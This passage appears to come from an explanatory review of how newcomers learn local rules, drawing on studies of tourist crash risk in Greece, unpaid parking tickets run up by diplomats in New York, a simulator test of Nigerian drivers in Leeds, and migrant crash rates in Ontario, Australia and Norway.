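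The crash records partly support this. The Greek risk figures given earlier come from *Accident risk of foreign drivers in various road environments*, by Yannis, Golias and Papadimitriou. They had no data on how far each group drove, so they used collisions between two cars from 1996 to 2001 in which the police blamed one driver. They assumed that the innocent drivers were a random sample of everyone on the road. If a nationality makes up 2% of the innocent drivers but 3% of those at fault, its drivers cause 1.5 times as many of these crashes as their share of traffic would predict. They then divided every figure by the lowest one for any group and type of road, which is why Greek drivers score 1.08 instead of 1.

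| Relative risk of being at fault | Greek | Albanian | EU-15 | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of these crashes | 1.08 | 1.41 | 1.50 | 1.93 |
| At junctions | 1.08 | 1.46 | 1.88 | 2.29 |
| Away from junctions | 1.09 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.59 |

"EU-15" means drivers from the EU's first 15 member countries, excluding Greece, most of whom were tourists or other visitors. "Other" includes both tourists and residents, and the Albanians were mostly immigrants living in Greece. EU-15 drivers had about 1.2 times the risk of Greek drivers away from junctions and 1.7 times the risk at junctions. Whether a crash happened at a junction was the only road feature that significantly changed the gap between nationalities at the 95% level; lighting and whether the road was in a town did not.

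Drivers at a junction have to read signs and markings and predict who will give way, so conflicting expectations should cause the most crashes there. But unfamiliar signs alone would produce the same pattern. Yannis and colleagues attribute the Albanians' lower risk to their greater familiarity with Greek roads and rules. That is plausible, though immigrants and tourists differ in many other ways.

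Later figures show a smaller gap. For 2011–15, Nikolaou, Folla and colleagues, in *Tourism and Road Accidents in Greece*, put foreign tourists at 1.25 times the Greek risk and immigrants at 1.05 times. The groups are defined differently from those in the earlier study, so the smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement. Tourists had 1.17 times the Greek risk in regions popular with tourists and 1.46 times elsewhere. The second figure rests on only 226 tourists, and the difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that locals who meet many tourists learn to allow for them.

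The method also leaves out single-vehicle crashes, such as a tourist running off a mountain road. It relies on the police to assign blame fairly, and a driver who can't explain himself in Greek may be at a disadvantage. Yannis and colleagues looked for bias by nationality and found no significant effect.

Copying local customs can't explain the tourists' extra risk by itself, because tourists who drove just like Greeks would be at fault about as often as Greeks. The exception is if tourists copy the customs badly. Overtaking on the inside, for instance, may be more dangerous for someone who hasn't learned when local drivers expect it.

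### Whether tourists pick up local habits

The Rhodes study has little direct evidence on this because the researchers did not survey any tourists on Rhodes. The Oslo residents were potential tourists, and the researchers did not ask whether they had been to Greece. Their answers may show what a northern European expects on arrival, but not how those expectations change after a week on the island. Using Oslo residents probably also exaggerates the contrast between tourists and local drivers, since Norway has some of the safest roads in Europe and is not one of the five countries that send Greece the most tourists.

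The better evidence comes from a survey by Bellos and colleagues of 1,349 tourists elsewhere in Greece, but two papers describe the result differently. Bellos and colleagues say that 41% of the tourists "reported non full compliance" with the traffic code while driving in Greece, which many drivers could also say about their own country. *Τουρισμός και Οδικά Ατυχήματα στην Ελλάδα*, a later paper in Greek by Γιαννής, Νικολάου and Φώλλα, describes the same 41% as less willing to comply fully than they were at home, and only this description implies that coming to Greece affected their willingness.

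Even if it did, the tourists weren't necessarily copying anyone. They may have relaxed because they were on holiday or thought nobody would catch them. Nævestad and colleagues favour enforcement as an explanation, since a similar share of the tourists thought there were too few traffic police, but these may not have been the same people. Many of the tourists were also uncomfortable with other drivers' speeding (45%) and dangerous overtaking (45%), so some who wanted more police may have wanted protection from other drivers.

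The differences by age provide a little more support. Among tourists under 25, 54% were dissatisfied with the police presence, compared with 39% of those aged 25 to 60. Young drivers were also more likely to admit driving drunk in Greece (20%, compared with about 13% of all drivers). But they may take more risks at home too, and the survey has no figure for how many of them drive drunk there. A stronger test would compare the same kind of driver under strict and lax enforcement, as with the diplomats in New York who learned that nobody enforced their parking fines.

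About 60% of the tourists said they found it easy to adapt to local driving habits, and 17% found it difficult. Most of them may have begun to drive like Greeks, or they may only have learned to cope with Greek drivers. Comments from riders on Rhodes suggest that they learned to cope. A few riders described tourists as drunk (three comments) or aggressive (two), but more complained that they were careless, lost or different. Nævestad and colleagues conclude that their results mainly support a clash of cultures, with some adaptation on both sides, and that they can't establish whether tourists adopt local habits.

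A newcomer can use a descriptive norm to predict what others will do or to decide what to do himself. A tourist on Rhodes needs to know that drivers seldom stop at crossings so that he can cross the road safely, but he can still stop at crossings when he drives. Over-imitation would mean treating a prediction about other drivers as a guide to his own driving, and neither survey measured whether tourists did this. The two uses are hard to separate in some situations, such as when everyone behind a driver expects him to speed. A driverless car has the same difficulty wherever the local custom is unlawful.

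## Diplomats' parking in New York before and after enforcement

Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations in New York could be almost certain that they would not be punished for parking illegally, whereas tourists in Greece could only guess whether the police would catch them. New York police ticketed the diplomats' cars, but diplomatic immunity meant that the city could not make them pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, the diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, totaling over $18 million in fines.

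The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel treated this as a natural experiment, a useful comparison that researchers did not have to set up. Officials from all over the world were doing similar jobs in the same part of Manhattan, with the same freedom to ignore fines. They compared 146 countries in a working paper, *Cultures of Corruption* (2006), and 149 in the published version, *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007). The two versions conflict on a point that matters for newcomers.

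About 43% of the tickets were for stopping in a loading zone, typically across someone's driveway or business entrance, and 7% were for blocking a fire hydrant. Most of these diplomats must soon have learned the rules, because they kept finding tickets on their cars. They could also park legally when they wanted to. Violations fell by roughly 80% for a while after the September 11 attacks in 2001, although the rules and the diplomats' immunity had not changed. Some diplomats may have driven less, but Fisman and Miguel suggest that others feared police harassment or bad publicity for their countries.

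### Corruption at home and tickets in New York

In the five years before enforcement, Kuwait's mission averaged 249 unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, Egypt's 141 and Nigeria's 59. Italy's averaged 15 and Germany's one, while Norway, Sweden, Japan and Canada had practically none. Fisman and Miguel related these differences to corruption at home with a regression:

log(1 + annual unpaid tickets) = α + β₁ log(diplomats) + β₂ corruption + controls + error

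The model predicts a country's parking tickets from the size of its mission, its score on a corruption index and, in some versions, other features such as average income. It uses the logarithm of the ticket count plus one, because zero has no logarithm and countries without tickets would otherwise drop out of the analysis. The index combines several surveys of experts and investors. It has an average of about zero and a standard deviation of about one, and higher scores mean more corruption.

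The coefficient β₂ measures how tickets change with corruption among missions of the same size. It was 1.04, or 0.56 after controlling for income, which means that a corruption score one point higher went with about 75% more tickets (strictly, 75% more "tickets plus one"). The published version uses a count model instead, and predicts about 80% fewer tickets for a country with Norway's corruption score than for one with Nigeria's.

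The corruption index on its own explains only 19% of the variation between countries in the logarithm of tickets per diplomat. Kuwait scores better than average on the index, while Colombia and Ecuador score worse than average but had no unpaid tickets.

The link also holds in other data and with other methods. Fisman and Miguel found a similar relationship among embassy diplomats in London, although the data were less detailed. Albergaria and Fávero (2017), in *Narrow Replication of Fisman and Miguel's (2007a) ‘Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement’*, confirmed the original findings with a model that allows for more than one reason why a country might have no tickets. This is the only reproduction listed in FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, and it tests the statistics without studying a new group of newcomers.

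### Income, sanctions at home and selection

In the published model, the link between corruption and parking violations holds after controlling for national income, even when the relationship with income is allowed to curve. Income matters here because corrupt countries tend to be poor, and a badly paid diplomat may not be able to afford a garage. The link was weaker in the working paper, where controlling for income roughly halved β₂. Also allowing for a curved relationship reduced it to 0.3, and it was no longer statistically significant.

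Fisman and Miguel also looked at the most harmful violations, such as blocking a hydrant or double-parking on a narrow cross street. A diplomat who was short of money could avoid these and still park illegally somewhere else, yet the same countries stood out. The pattern also held for tickets issued at night or away from the UN, when or where few diplomats can have been parking for work. Income therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the researchers had data only on national incomes and government wages, not on each diplomat's earnings.

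There is also little evidence that Norwegians behaved well because they feared trouble in Oslo. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking in New York over the whole period, most of them about the problem in general. Diplomats who got tickets early in a posting didn't leave sooner, and a former city commissioner told Fisman and Miguel that missions rarely, if ever, punished their staff for tickets.

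Fisman and Miguel acknowledge that this evidence is not conclusive. If diplomats obey because they expect punishment at home, there will be few scandals to report and few people to recall. They reply that the tickets would still reflect what each country tolerates, even if they were weaker evidence of a diplomat's own values. This reasonably defends their measure of corruption. For the study of newcomers, though, it matters whether a Norwegian diplomat parks legally out of conviction or because he expects his employer to punish him, since in the second case he is still under enforcement.

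One objection is that corrupt governments may select their more corrupt officials for New York. The researchers had no statistical test for this. They argue that missions select for similar qualities, such as English and diplomatic experience, and that a New York posting offers fewer opportunities for graft than a job in customs. Their only evidence is a survey in Kenya that ranked diplomatic missions fifth least corrupt of 34 ministries. If that is typical, selection would make the link between corruption at home and parking violations look weaker than it is, but a survey from one country is weak evidence.

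### Tickets and time in the city

Fisman and Miguel could also follow individual diplomats, because the UN publishes a list of mission staff twice a year. The regression in the working paper has one observation for each diplomat in each month:

log(1 + monthly unpaid tickets) = αₜ + β₁ log(months in New York) + β₂ log(months in New York) × corruption + controls + error

Here αₜ captures anything that affected all diplomats in a given month. The coefficient β₁ measures how tickets grew with time in the city for a diplomat from a country with average corruption, and β₂ measures whether tickets grew faster for diplomats from more corrupt countries.

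Fisman and Miguel estimate that a diplomat's parking tickets rose by 8–18% with each doubling of time in New York. Going from month 3 to month 24 takes three doublings, so tickets would rise by roughly 26–64% over that period (1.08³ ≈ 1.26 and 1.18³ ≈ 1.64).

These percentages are slightly too high. Assuming natural logarithms, the coefficients behind them, 0.083 and 0.185, give the effect of multiplying time in the city by about 2.7. Doubling that time corresponds to a 6–14% increase in "tickets plus one", and three doublings to a 19–47% increase. A diplomat with one ticket a month in month 3 would therefore have between 1.4 and 1.9 a month by month 24.

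The larger coefficient comes from comparing each diplomat's record with their own earlier record, so the rise can't be due to the worst offenders staying longest. The rise could be partly due to new arrivals not having a car yet. The vehicle data cover whole missions in 2006, so they can't show whether this was the case.

The estimate is also weak evidence of how quickly diplomats learned. The regression uses the logarithm of time, which assumes that tickets grow by the same percentage between months 3 and 6 as between months 12 and 24. Diplomats may well have learned fastest at the start, but the estimate can't show this because the regression assumes it.

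### Two predictions

Fisman and Miguel considered two things that newcomers might be learning. If diplomats were adopting American norms, those from corrupt countries should have collected fewer tickets over time, while those from countries like Norway, who already parked legally, should have continued to do so. If they were instead learning that nobody enforced the fines, tickets should have risen, especially among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, who had the most room to get worse.

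The working paper's results fit neither prediction fully. Tickets rose, which is evidence against diplomats adopting American norms. But they rose most among diplomats from corrupt countries, so the groups drew further apart instead of converging on a common "no enforcement" level. Perhaps all the diplomats learned that the fines were harmless but differed in how much they wanted to take advantage of this.

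In the published version this result is reversed. Diplomats from the least corrupt countries now show the fastest proportional increases, which Fisman and Miguel interpret as partial convergence on "no enforcement". The coefficients imply these increases between months 3 and 24:

| | 2006 working paper | 2007 published version |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Before enforcement | Before and after enforcement |
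| Observations (one diplomat in one month) | 14,408 | 40,929 |
| Average time in New York | 25 months | 8 months |
| What the percentages measure | Tickets plus one | Tickets |
| Increase at Nigeria's corruption score | 56% | 14% |
| Increase at Norway's corruption score | 27% | 38% |

Based on the published figures, a diplomat from a country with Nigeria's score would get 3.4 times as many tickets in month 3 as one from a country with Norway's score, and 2.8 times as many in month 24. The gap narrows, but most of it remains after two years.

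The different units may explain part of the reversal. If one diplomat goes from 0.1 tickets a month to 0.2 and another from 2 to 3, the first has the larger proportional increase (100% against 50%), but the second has the larger increase in "tickets plus one" (33% against 9%). The units probably don't explain all of it, because Fisman and Miguel say a linear model gave results similar to the published ones.

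The samples also differ. For the working paper, the researchers took names from the parking tickets and looked them up in the UN lists, which would leave out anyone who never got an unpaid ticket. Many of those people would have come from the least corrupt countries. For the published version, the researchers started from the lists.

The published result is also uncertain. When the researchers compared each diplomat with himself in a linear model, the difference between more and less corrupt countries was no longer statistically significant. The article's text gives the overall increase in tickets as 8.4% for each additional month, which would multiply them more than fivefold between months 3 and 24. But the table measures time in logarithms, which implies an increase of about 6% each time a diplomat's stay doubles, or 19% over the same period. Both versions support the finding that diplomats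 got more tickets the longer they stayed, but it remains uncertain which diplomats changed most.

### Other newcomers who did not get worse

New York's taxi drivers resemble the diplomats in some ways but not in this one. *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision* (Tang, 2020) studied more than 430,000 taxi trips from the city's two main airports to Manhattan in 2013. Trips from LaGuardia, where the fare depends on distance, averaged 5.6% longer than the best route, compared with 1.5% for trips from JFK, which has a flat fare.

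About 94% of the city's taxi drivers were born abroad. Tang guessed their home countries from their names and found that drivers from more corrupt countries took longer detours from LaGuardia, but not from JFK. The authorities penalised drivers for unreasonable routes on fewer than one ride in 100,000, so enforcement was weak here too. Yet drivers, even those who seemed new to the job, did not take longer detours as they gained experience.

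However, a new taxi driver may not be new to the city, whereas a diplomat's immunity begins with the job. Tang had no data on how long the drivers had lived in the United States, and acknowledges that they may have learned local norms before their first trip.

In *Corruption and culture*, Barr and Serra (2010) ran a bribery experiment with students. They could predict which undergraduates would act corruptly from the level of corruption in their home countries, but this did not work for graduate students. When they repeated the experiment two years later, students who had spent longer in the UK were less likely to bribe. One possible reason for the contrast with diplomats is that ordinary student life offers few chances to learn that bribery goes unpunished, whereas a diplomat could learn within a few months that parking violations do.

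### When the city could take the plates

Enforcement against diplomats began on November 1, 2002, under a *Memorandum of Understanding* between the U.S. Department of State and the City of New York. If a diplomat's car had three or more tickets unanswered for over 100 days, its registration could not be renewed, and the State Department would then recall its plates. A separate law allowed the government to deduct unpaid fines from a country's foreign aid, but it never did so.

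The average country's unpaid tickets fell from about 196 a year to fewer than four, a drop of 98%. Kuwait's mission, formerly the worst, went from more than 2,000 a year to one or two. Most of the improvement came from changes in how diplomats parked, rather than from their paying more of their tickets. When Fisman and Miguel counted paid tickets too, the fall was nearly as large. Their estimate implies a drop of about 94%, after allowing for the different lengths of the periods before and after enforcement began.

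Fisman and Miguel describe the fall in violations as immediate. Yet tickets issued under the new rule could not count against a car until they were more than 100 days old, which first happened in February 2003. Diplomats must therefore have been responding to the penalty they expected. They had good reason to take the threat seriously, since the authorities had just taken plates from the vehicles of 30 countries. So a briefing can change deliberate non-compliance very quickly if it announces a penalty that people believe will be enforced.

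Besides the threat to diplomats' plates, the U.S. Department of State and the City of New York agreed on 530 reserved parking spaces for missions and consulates, a panel to hear disputes, and orientation sessions on the new rules. The head of each mission would get a monthly report naming the cars that had reached the three-ticket limit, and a mission with 40 overdue tickets could lose a reserved space. Mission heads could therefore identify the worst offenders and had a reason to speak to them. The figures can't show how much of the effect came from this supervision and how much from the threat to each diplomat's own plates.

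The study's working paper concentrates on the years without enforcement and stresses how much norms matter without it. The published version gives enforcement equal weight and concludes that it appears to have a larger effect than differences in norms between countries. According to Gelman, in *Corruption and parking tickets*, Fisman objected to a news report that had reduced the study to the lesson that enforcement works. Fisman argued that enforcement had worked in a country with a culture of obeying the law, at least on parking, and might be harder to achieve elsewhere.

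### What a community wants and what it will punish

A driver who gets a ticket usually has to pay it, so most newcomers learn what a community wants and what it will punish at the same time. Diplomats could also learn from tickets where the city didn't want them to park, but because they had immunity, they learned that the city couldn't stop them when they ignored the tickets. Their parking got worse as they learned more about New York, so newcomers don't necessarily behave better as they get to know a place.

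When enforcement is strict, it is hard to tell whether drivers have accepted a norm or only fear the penalty, because either would lead them to park legally. The difference appears when enforcement is absent or changes. The Norwegians who parked legally for five years without any threat from the city had evidently brought a norm with them, unless they were worried about how their employer would react. The diplomats who stopped parking illegally in November 2002 had learned about a penalty, since it is unlikely that so many of them came to accept the norm in the same month.

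The pattern after 2002 supports this. Tickets fell sharply overall, but corruption in diplomats' home countries predicted proportional differences between countries about as well as before. Enforcement seems to have deterred illegal parking without removing whatever had made some diplomats readier to do it. Fisman and Miguel suggest that people who get used to obeying a rule might keep obeying it after enforcement ends, but they could not test this because enforcement continued.

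An official at North Korea's mission denied that it owed the city money and said that it always paid because three unpaid tickets would block the renewal of its permits, according to NTD. A mission that pays for this reason may stop if the threat lapses, as it sometimes has. NBC New York's *I-Team* found that Russia had 46 tickets more than 100 days overdue, far above the limit of three. NBC New York learned only after this report that the State Department had held up more than two dozen Russian registrations.

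The old debts are perhaps the clearest sign of what the missions had learned. The three-ticket rule for UN diplomats counted only tickets issued from November 2002. In 2014, foreign missions still owed the city more than $16 million, mostly for tickets from before 2002, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Diplomats owe $16 million in unpaid NYC parking tickets*. Many of the drivers responsible had presumably gone home, but their missions could have paid at any time.

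## Migrant drivers in the years after arrival

The largest study of migrant drivers found close to the opposite of what we would expect if a newcomer's main problem were not knowing the local norms. In that case, migrants would be most dangerous when they arrive and become safer each year, because they have years to learn how people drive in their new country, whereas a tourist may have only a week. They also have to pay their fines, unlike the diplomats in New York, whose parking got worse the longer they stayed.

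### Nigerian drivers on a simulated British road

A much smaller study looked more closely at how migrants drive. Jamson, Uzondu and Hibberd (2020), in *Can infrastructure improvements mitigate unsafe traffic safety culture*, tested 48 drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Sixteen had driven only in Nigeria, 16 in both Nigeria and the UK, and 16 only in the UK. Each drove two versions of a 20-kilometre road, taking about 26 minutes each time. One version had few signs and markings and no traffic lights, while the other had all of these, to British standards.

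Three of the seven test situations were at traffic lights, so the researchers could analyse them only on the road that had lights. One light turned amber 2.5 seconds before the driver reached it, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they ran the red. At another, drivers had to wait 45 seconds for green. Those who had driven only in Nigeria were more likely to creep forward, and once the light changed they reached the speed limit in about half the time the others took. The third light was green, but cars were waiting on the side roads. The Nigeria-only group approached it 7 to 8 mph faster than the other two groups.

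Both versions of the road included the other four situations: a 2.5-kilometre stretch with a 30 mph limit, a car pulling out from a side road, and two opportunities to overtake. On the better-marked road, a sign and double white lines prohibited overtaking at the second.

| | Nigeria only | Nigeria and UK | UK only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crept forward at the red light | 63% | 38% | 31% |
| Time to reach the speed limit after green | 12 s | 23 s | 26 s |
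| Speed approaching the green light | 39.9 mph | 31.6 mph | 33.3 mph |
| Speed in the 30 mph zone, without signs | 44.5 mph | 34.7 mph | 35.5 mph |
| Speed in the 30 mph zone, with signs | 43.6 mph | 32.5 mph | 32.8 mph |
| Time to brake for the car pulling out, without signs | 3.0 s | 2.6 s | 2.5 s |
| Time to brake for the car pulling out, with signs | 2.9 s | 2.6 s | 2.6 s |
| Gap to the car ahead when starting to overtake, without signs | 0.47 s | 0.51 s | 0.71 s |
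| Gap to the car ahead when starting to overtake, with signs | 0.39 s | 0.69 s | 0.74 s |
| Overtook at the second opportunity, no lines | 8 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Overtook at the second opportunity, double white lines | 11 of 16 | 5 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

In most of these situations, Nigerians who had driven in the UK behaved much like the British drivers. When the car pulled out, both groups braked about 0.4 seconds sooner than the Nigeria-only drivers. The Nigeria-only drivers were doing about 50 mph, so in that extra time they travelled roughly nine metres further before braking.

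In the 30 mph zone, all three groups were speeding most of the time. The figure was about 80% for the UK-only drivers, 70% for the drivers with experience of both countries, and 90% for the Nigeria-only group. The migrants seem to have learned how fast people drive in Britain rather than to follow the posted limit. The gap in speed is uncertain, because the paper's text puts the Nigeria-only group 4 to 7 mph above the others, while the averages in its table imply about 10 mph.

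The results for overtaking were different. The drivers with experience of both countries were between the other two groups in how close they got to the car ahead. Five of them crossed the double white lines, compared with one British driver. With only 16 drivers in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance, but the lack of a significant difference also does not establish that the two groups drive alike.

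Better signs and markings had no significant effect in any of the four situations. Speed limit signs lowered the Nigeria-only group's average speed by less than 1 mph. More of these drivers overtook where double white lines prohibited it than where overtaking was allowed, and Jamson and colleagues suggest that they may not have known what the lines meant. Like a briefing, a sign can only help drivers who understand it and are willing to comply. The drivers with experience of both countries were speeding 80% of the time without signs and 60% with them, but the study may have been too small to detect modest effects.

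### Whether experience made the difference

Jamson and colleagues think that exposure to British traffic may explain why the Nigerians who had driven in the UK were safer. However, they tested each driver only once, so they don't know how these people drove when they first arrived. The Nigerians who chose to drive in Britain may have been more careful to begin with. Jamson and colleagues say these drivers had also passed the British hazard perception test, and preparing for it may be why they braked sooner. The test would also have kept out some people who reacted slowly.

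The drivers in the Nigeria-only group were presumably also on the unfamiliar side of the road, since Nigerians drive on the right. This may have slowed their reactions, but there is no obvious reason it would make them speed.

The researchers also did not analyse how long each migrant had been driving in the UK, so the results would look the same whether Nigerians adapted to British roads in a month or in ten years.

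The researchers advertised for participants at the university and in the city centre, so even those who had driven only in Nigeria had probably seen British traffic as pedestrians or passengers. If they had been in Leeds for long, watching that traffic had not been enough to change how they drove.

The drivers also completed a questionnaire about violations, errors and lapses. The Nigeria-only group scored highest on eight of the nine violations that differed significantly between groups, such as ignoring give-way signs. On six of those eight, the drivers with experience of both countries were closer to the Nigeria-only group than to the British drivers, which conflicts with how they drove in the simulator. But the questions covered the previous two years, so anyone who had moved recently may have been describing their driving in Nigeria.

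The migrants also reported four of the six lapses that differed between groups, such as failing to see a pedestrian stepping out, more often than either of the other groups did. The researchers had not expected this. Old and new habits may interfere with each other, so that migrants break fewer rules deliberately but still make mistakes. This is only a guess, because the study had 16 people per group and relied on self-reported data.

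### Serious crashes in Ontario

Donald Redelmeier, a doctor at the University of Toronto, and his colleagues used health records to study crashes among migrants in Ontario, Canada. According to University of Toronto Magazine's *Bad Drivers?*, they identified everyone aged 16 to 65 who lived in the province between April 1995 and March 2006. They counted people as recent immigrants if they got their first Ontario health insurance card during that period. Taken literally, this definition would include a Canadian who had moved from Quebec. They matched 965,829 immigrants with 3,272,393 long-term residents of the same age and sex who lived in similar places.

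Over a median of eight years, 1,527 of the immigrants and 9,448 of the long-term residents went to hospital after crashing a car they were driving. That is 158 per 100,000 immigrants and 289 per 100,000 residents, an odds ratio of 0.55. Because such crashes are rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of probabilities. Adjusted for other differences between the groups, the immigrants' crash rate was 39% lower than the residents'.

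The gap in immigrants' favor was largest in the first years after arrival. Redelmeier told The Varsity (*Crash test*, 2011) that it was still there after the fifth and sixth years, and that there was no year in which immigrants had the higher risk. If ignorance of Canadian roads were the main cause of serious crashes among migrants, their risk should have been highest in the first years.

Newcomers can still have trouble with unfamiliar roads. In *Crashes involving road users who have recently arrived in South Australia*, Thompson, Lindsay and Baldock (2023) studied 56 people admitted to an Adelaide hospital after a crash within a year of arriving in Australia. These people were more likely than other patients to have been at fault, and the drivers among them were more likely to have left their lane or crashed on a fast rural road. The researchers think that confusion about the roads or rules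 may have caused some of the crashes. But the 56 included tourists as well as migrants, and migrants could be at fault in a larger share of their crashes than locals while still having fewer crashes overall.

### Less driving

The Ontario rates are per person, and many of those people may not have driven at all. If immigrants drive much less than residents, their risk per kilometre could still be higher.

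Redelmeier acknowledged that immigrants are less likely to own a car, have shorter commutes and use public transport more. He told the Red Deer Advocate (*Immigrant drivers deemed safer*) that these differences were not nearly large enough to explain a 40–50% reduction. But he was relying on other studies of immigrants' travel, not on how far the people in his own study drove. Less driving would explain the whole adjusted gap if immigrants drove 39% less than similar residents. That seems high as an average over eight years, but quite possible for someone's first year in the country.

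The researchers found the same pattern among the richest immigrants and in rural areas without public transport. These findings count against the idea that immigrants crash less because they can't afford cars or because they take the bus. But even a well-paid migrant in a village may take a year to get a licence and a car.

Less driving could also explain why the gap was largest at first. Aydın, Dağlı and Çadırcı surveyed immigrants in Turkey and found that car ownership rose gradually with length of stay (*An evaluation study on immigrants′ transport system adaptation behaviour*). They also cite research in the United States showing that many immigrants buy cars once they are financially secure. If car ownership rose in the same way among Ontario's immigrants, their crashes would become more frequent even if they drove as carefully as before.

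### The comparison with pedestrians

There is also good evidence that avoiding hospitals isn't what makes immigrants appear safer. Redelmeier and colleagues found that immigrants were about as likely as other residents to go to hospital with pedestrian injuries caused by cars, and a reluctance to seek treatment should affect pedestrians and drivers alike.

The comparison is weaker evidence about caution, because the pedestrian figures are compatible with immigrants being more careful, driving less, or both. Immigrants did not have fewer injuries on foot than residents, which might suggest that they were not more careful in general. But people without cars walk more, and if immigrants walked 25% further than residents, an equal number of injuries would mean that their risk per kilometre walked was 20% lower.

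### Caution and selection

Redelmeier's own explanation was that long-term residents become complacent after years of driving without incident, and stop bothering with seat belts and speed limits. He also suggested that immigrants stay careful about stop signs because they want to avoid trouble with the authorities. This caution would affect drivers more than pedestrians, and it is reasonable if migrants face higher penalties. Aydın and colleagues cite a study which found that minor traffic offences can lead to an immigrant's arrest and deportation, and point out that this may make people reluctant to drive at all.

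Caution can partly substitute for knowledge. A driver who doesn't know whether he may turn right on red can wait for the green light, which delays him a few seconds and perhaps gets him honked at. But this works only if he realises that he is unsure. Visitors to New Zealand who pull out onto the wrong side of the road usually have no doubt at the time that it is the correct one. A migrant's caution is therefore likely to do more to prevent speeding or risky turns than to prevent errors caused by habit.

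The Ontario study did not measure caution, so the support for caution as an explanation is how well it fits the pattern. If people become less cautious as they get used to a place, that would explain why the gap was largest in the first years.

Selection explains the gap less well. Canada's immigration policy favours people with more education and higher incomes, which may indirectly screen out bad drivers, as Redelmeier acknowledged. But the gap appeared at every level of income, so differences in wealth are unlikely to explain it. Selection also happens before migrants arrive, so it would produce a fairly constant advantage. Because the gap shrinks, something must change after arrival, such as how much or how carefully migrants drive.

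Some of the change may have nothing to do with driving. *The shrinking health advantage*, a study of immigrants under 25 in Ontario, found that recent arrivals had 21% fewer accidental injuries of all kinds than those who had been there longest, and those in between had 10% fewer. Young children, who don't drive, had the highest rate of injury. The figures compare different people in 2011–12 rather than the same people over time, but they suggest that migrants start out safer in several areas, not only driving.

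### Converging with local drivers

A longer Australian study, *Acculturation and risk of traffic crashes in young Asian-born Australian drivers* (Boufous, Möller and colleagues, 2023), linked a survey of 20,806 drivers aged 17 to 24 to police, hospital and death records up to 2016. Six months after the survey, drivers born in Asia had 0.41 times the crash risk of those born in Australia. After 13 years the ratio had risen to 0.94. The researchers attribute the rise to acculturation: the Asian-born drivers came to drive like Australians.

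The ratio could have risen without anyone driving worse, because young drivers generally become safer as they get older. If the risk for Australian-born drivers fell from 100 to 40 on some scale, and the risk for Asian-born drivers fell from 41 to 38, the ratio would rise by about as much as it did in the study, because the Australian-born drivers' risk would have fallen close to the migrants' level.

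The study also counted time from the survey rather than from arrival, so it grouped drivers who had come to Australia as babies with those who had arrived the month before. The final ratio is imprecise too, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 1.36, so the Asian-born drivers' risk may still have been a third lower than that of the others.

An earlier paper on the same drivers, *Risky driving behavior and road traffic crashes among young Asian Australian drivers* (2010), found that about 26% of those born in Asia reported a high level of risky driving, compared with 32% of the Australian-born. This difference is small given that the Asian-born drivers had roughly half the crash risk. Either the questionnaire missed much of what made them safer, or they drove less.

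### The opposite result in Norway

Norwegian researchers found that migrants from many countries had more crashes than locals. In *Innvandreres ulykkesrisiko og forhold til trafikksikkerhet*, Nordbakke and Assum (2008) report an analysis that linked police records of injury crashes in 2002–06 to the registers of residents and driving licences. The analysis covered people with a Norwegian licence, and its "non-Western" group came from Eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union, Asia, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America.

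| Drivers in injury crashes per 1,000 licences per year | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Norway | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Born in a Western country | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Born in a non-Western country | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| Born in the Middle East | 10.3 | 5.6 |

Part of the contrast with Ontario comes from dividing crashes by the number of licence holders instead of the number of people. Only half of adults born in non-Western countries had a Norwegian car licence, compared with 74% of those born in Norway. Dividing the same crashes by all adults gives about 3.4 per 1,000 for the non-Western group and 2.6 for the Norwegian-born. The ratio falls from nearly 2 to about 1.3, still well above the figure for Ontario.

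The rest could have several causes. The two countries admit different migrants, and Norway's figures include less serious crashes. Migrants with a licence may also drive further than locals, especially if they drive for a living. The Norwegian study had no data on distance, but it cites a Swedish study that did. Men born in the Middle East had 3.9 times as many crashes per licence as Swedish-born men, and 3.1 times as many per kilometre. Allowing for distance removed about a quarter of the excess. In the Swedish study, people born in the Middle East also held 45% of immigrants' taxi licences, which helps to explain why they drove so far.

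Extra driving can't explain all the extra crashes, since most of the Swedish gap remains after allowing for distance driven. They may reflect habits or knowledge carried over from home, but older cars and driving in busy cities could also contribute. Assum and Nordbakke (2013), in *Accidents risk and road safety among immigrants in Norway*, add language problems and worries about family in the country of origin to the possible causes.

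### Whether the risk falls with time

It is hard to tell from such registers whether migrants' driving improves. Drivers from the former Soviet Union had held their Norwegian licences for an average of only two to three years when they crashed, compared with about 14 years for Norwegian-born drivers. Most of these migrants had come to Norway recently and had not had time to crash later, so the short average does not show that they were most dangerous at the start.

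To allow for this, the researchers divided the average age of all licences in each group by the average age of licences held by drivers who crashed. A higher ratio means that crashes tend to happen sooner after drivers get their licence. The ratio was 1.8 for non-Western men and 1.7 for Norwegian-born men, and 1.4 for non-Western women and 1.5 for Norwegian-born women. Crashes were therefore concentrated among people with newer licences to about the same extent in both groups. This measure is crude, but it gives no sign that migrants have an unusually dangerous first few years and then improve.

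There is some evidence that what happens at the start matters. A Swedish study found that immigrants who had exchanged a foreign licence for a Swedish one had a higher crash risk than those who had taken a new test. The test may have taught drivers something or kept out the worst ones. The two groups also came largely from different countries or arrived at different times, because Sweden restricted exchanges in 1991. Norwegian focus groups suggested that people who had already driven in their home country might find it harder to adjust than those who had not. That would make sense if the main difficulty was replacing a habit.

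### What migrants learn from locals

Length of residence is only a rough guide to how much a migrant has adapted, since one person can live somewhere for ten years among people from home while another works with locals from the first week. Juárez, Honkaniemi and colleagues (2023), in *Is duration of residence a proxy for acculturation?*, compared length of residence with acculturation in 17 studies of smoking, drinking, drug use, diet and exercise. In most of them, behaviour that changed with one measure did not change, or changed inconsistently, with the other.

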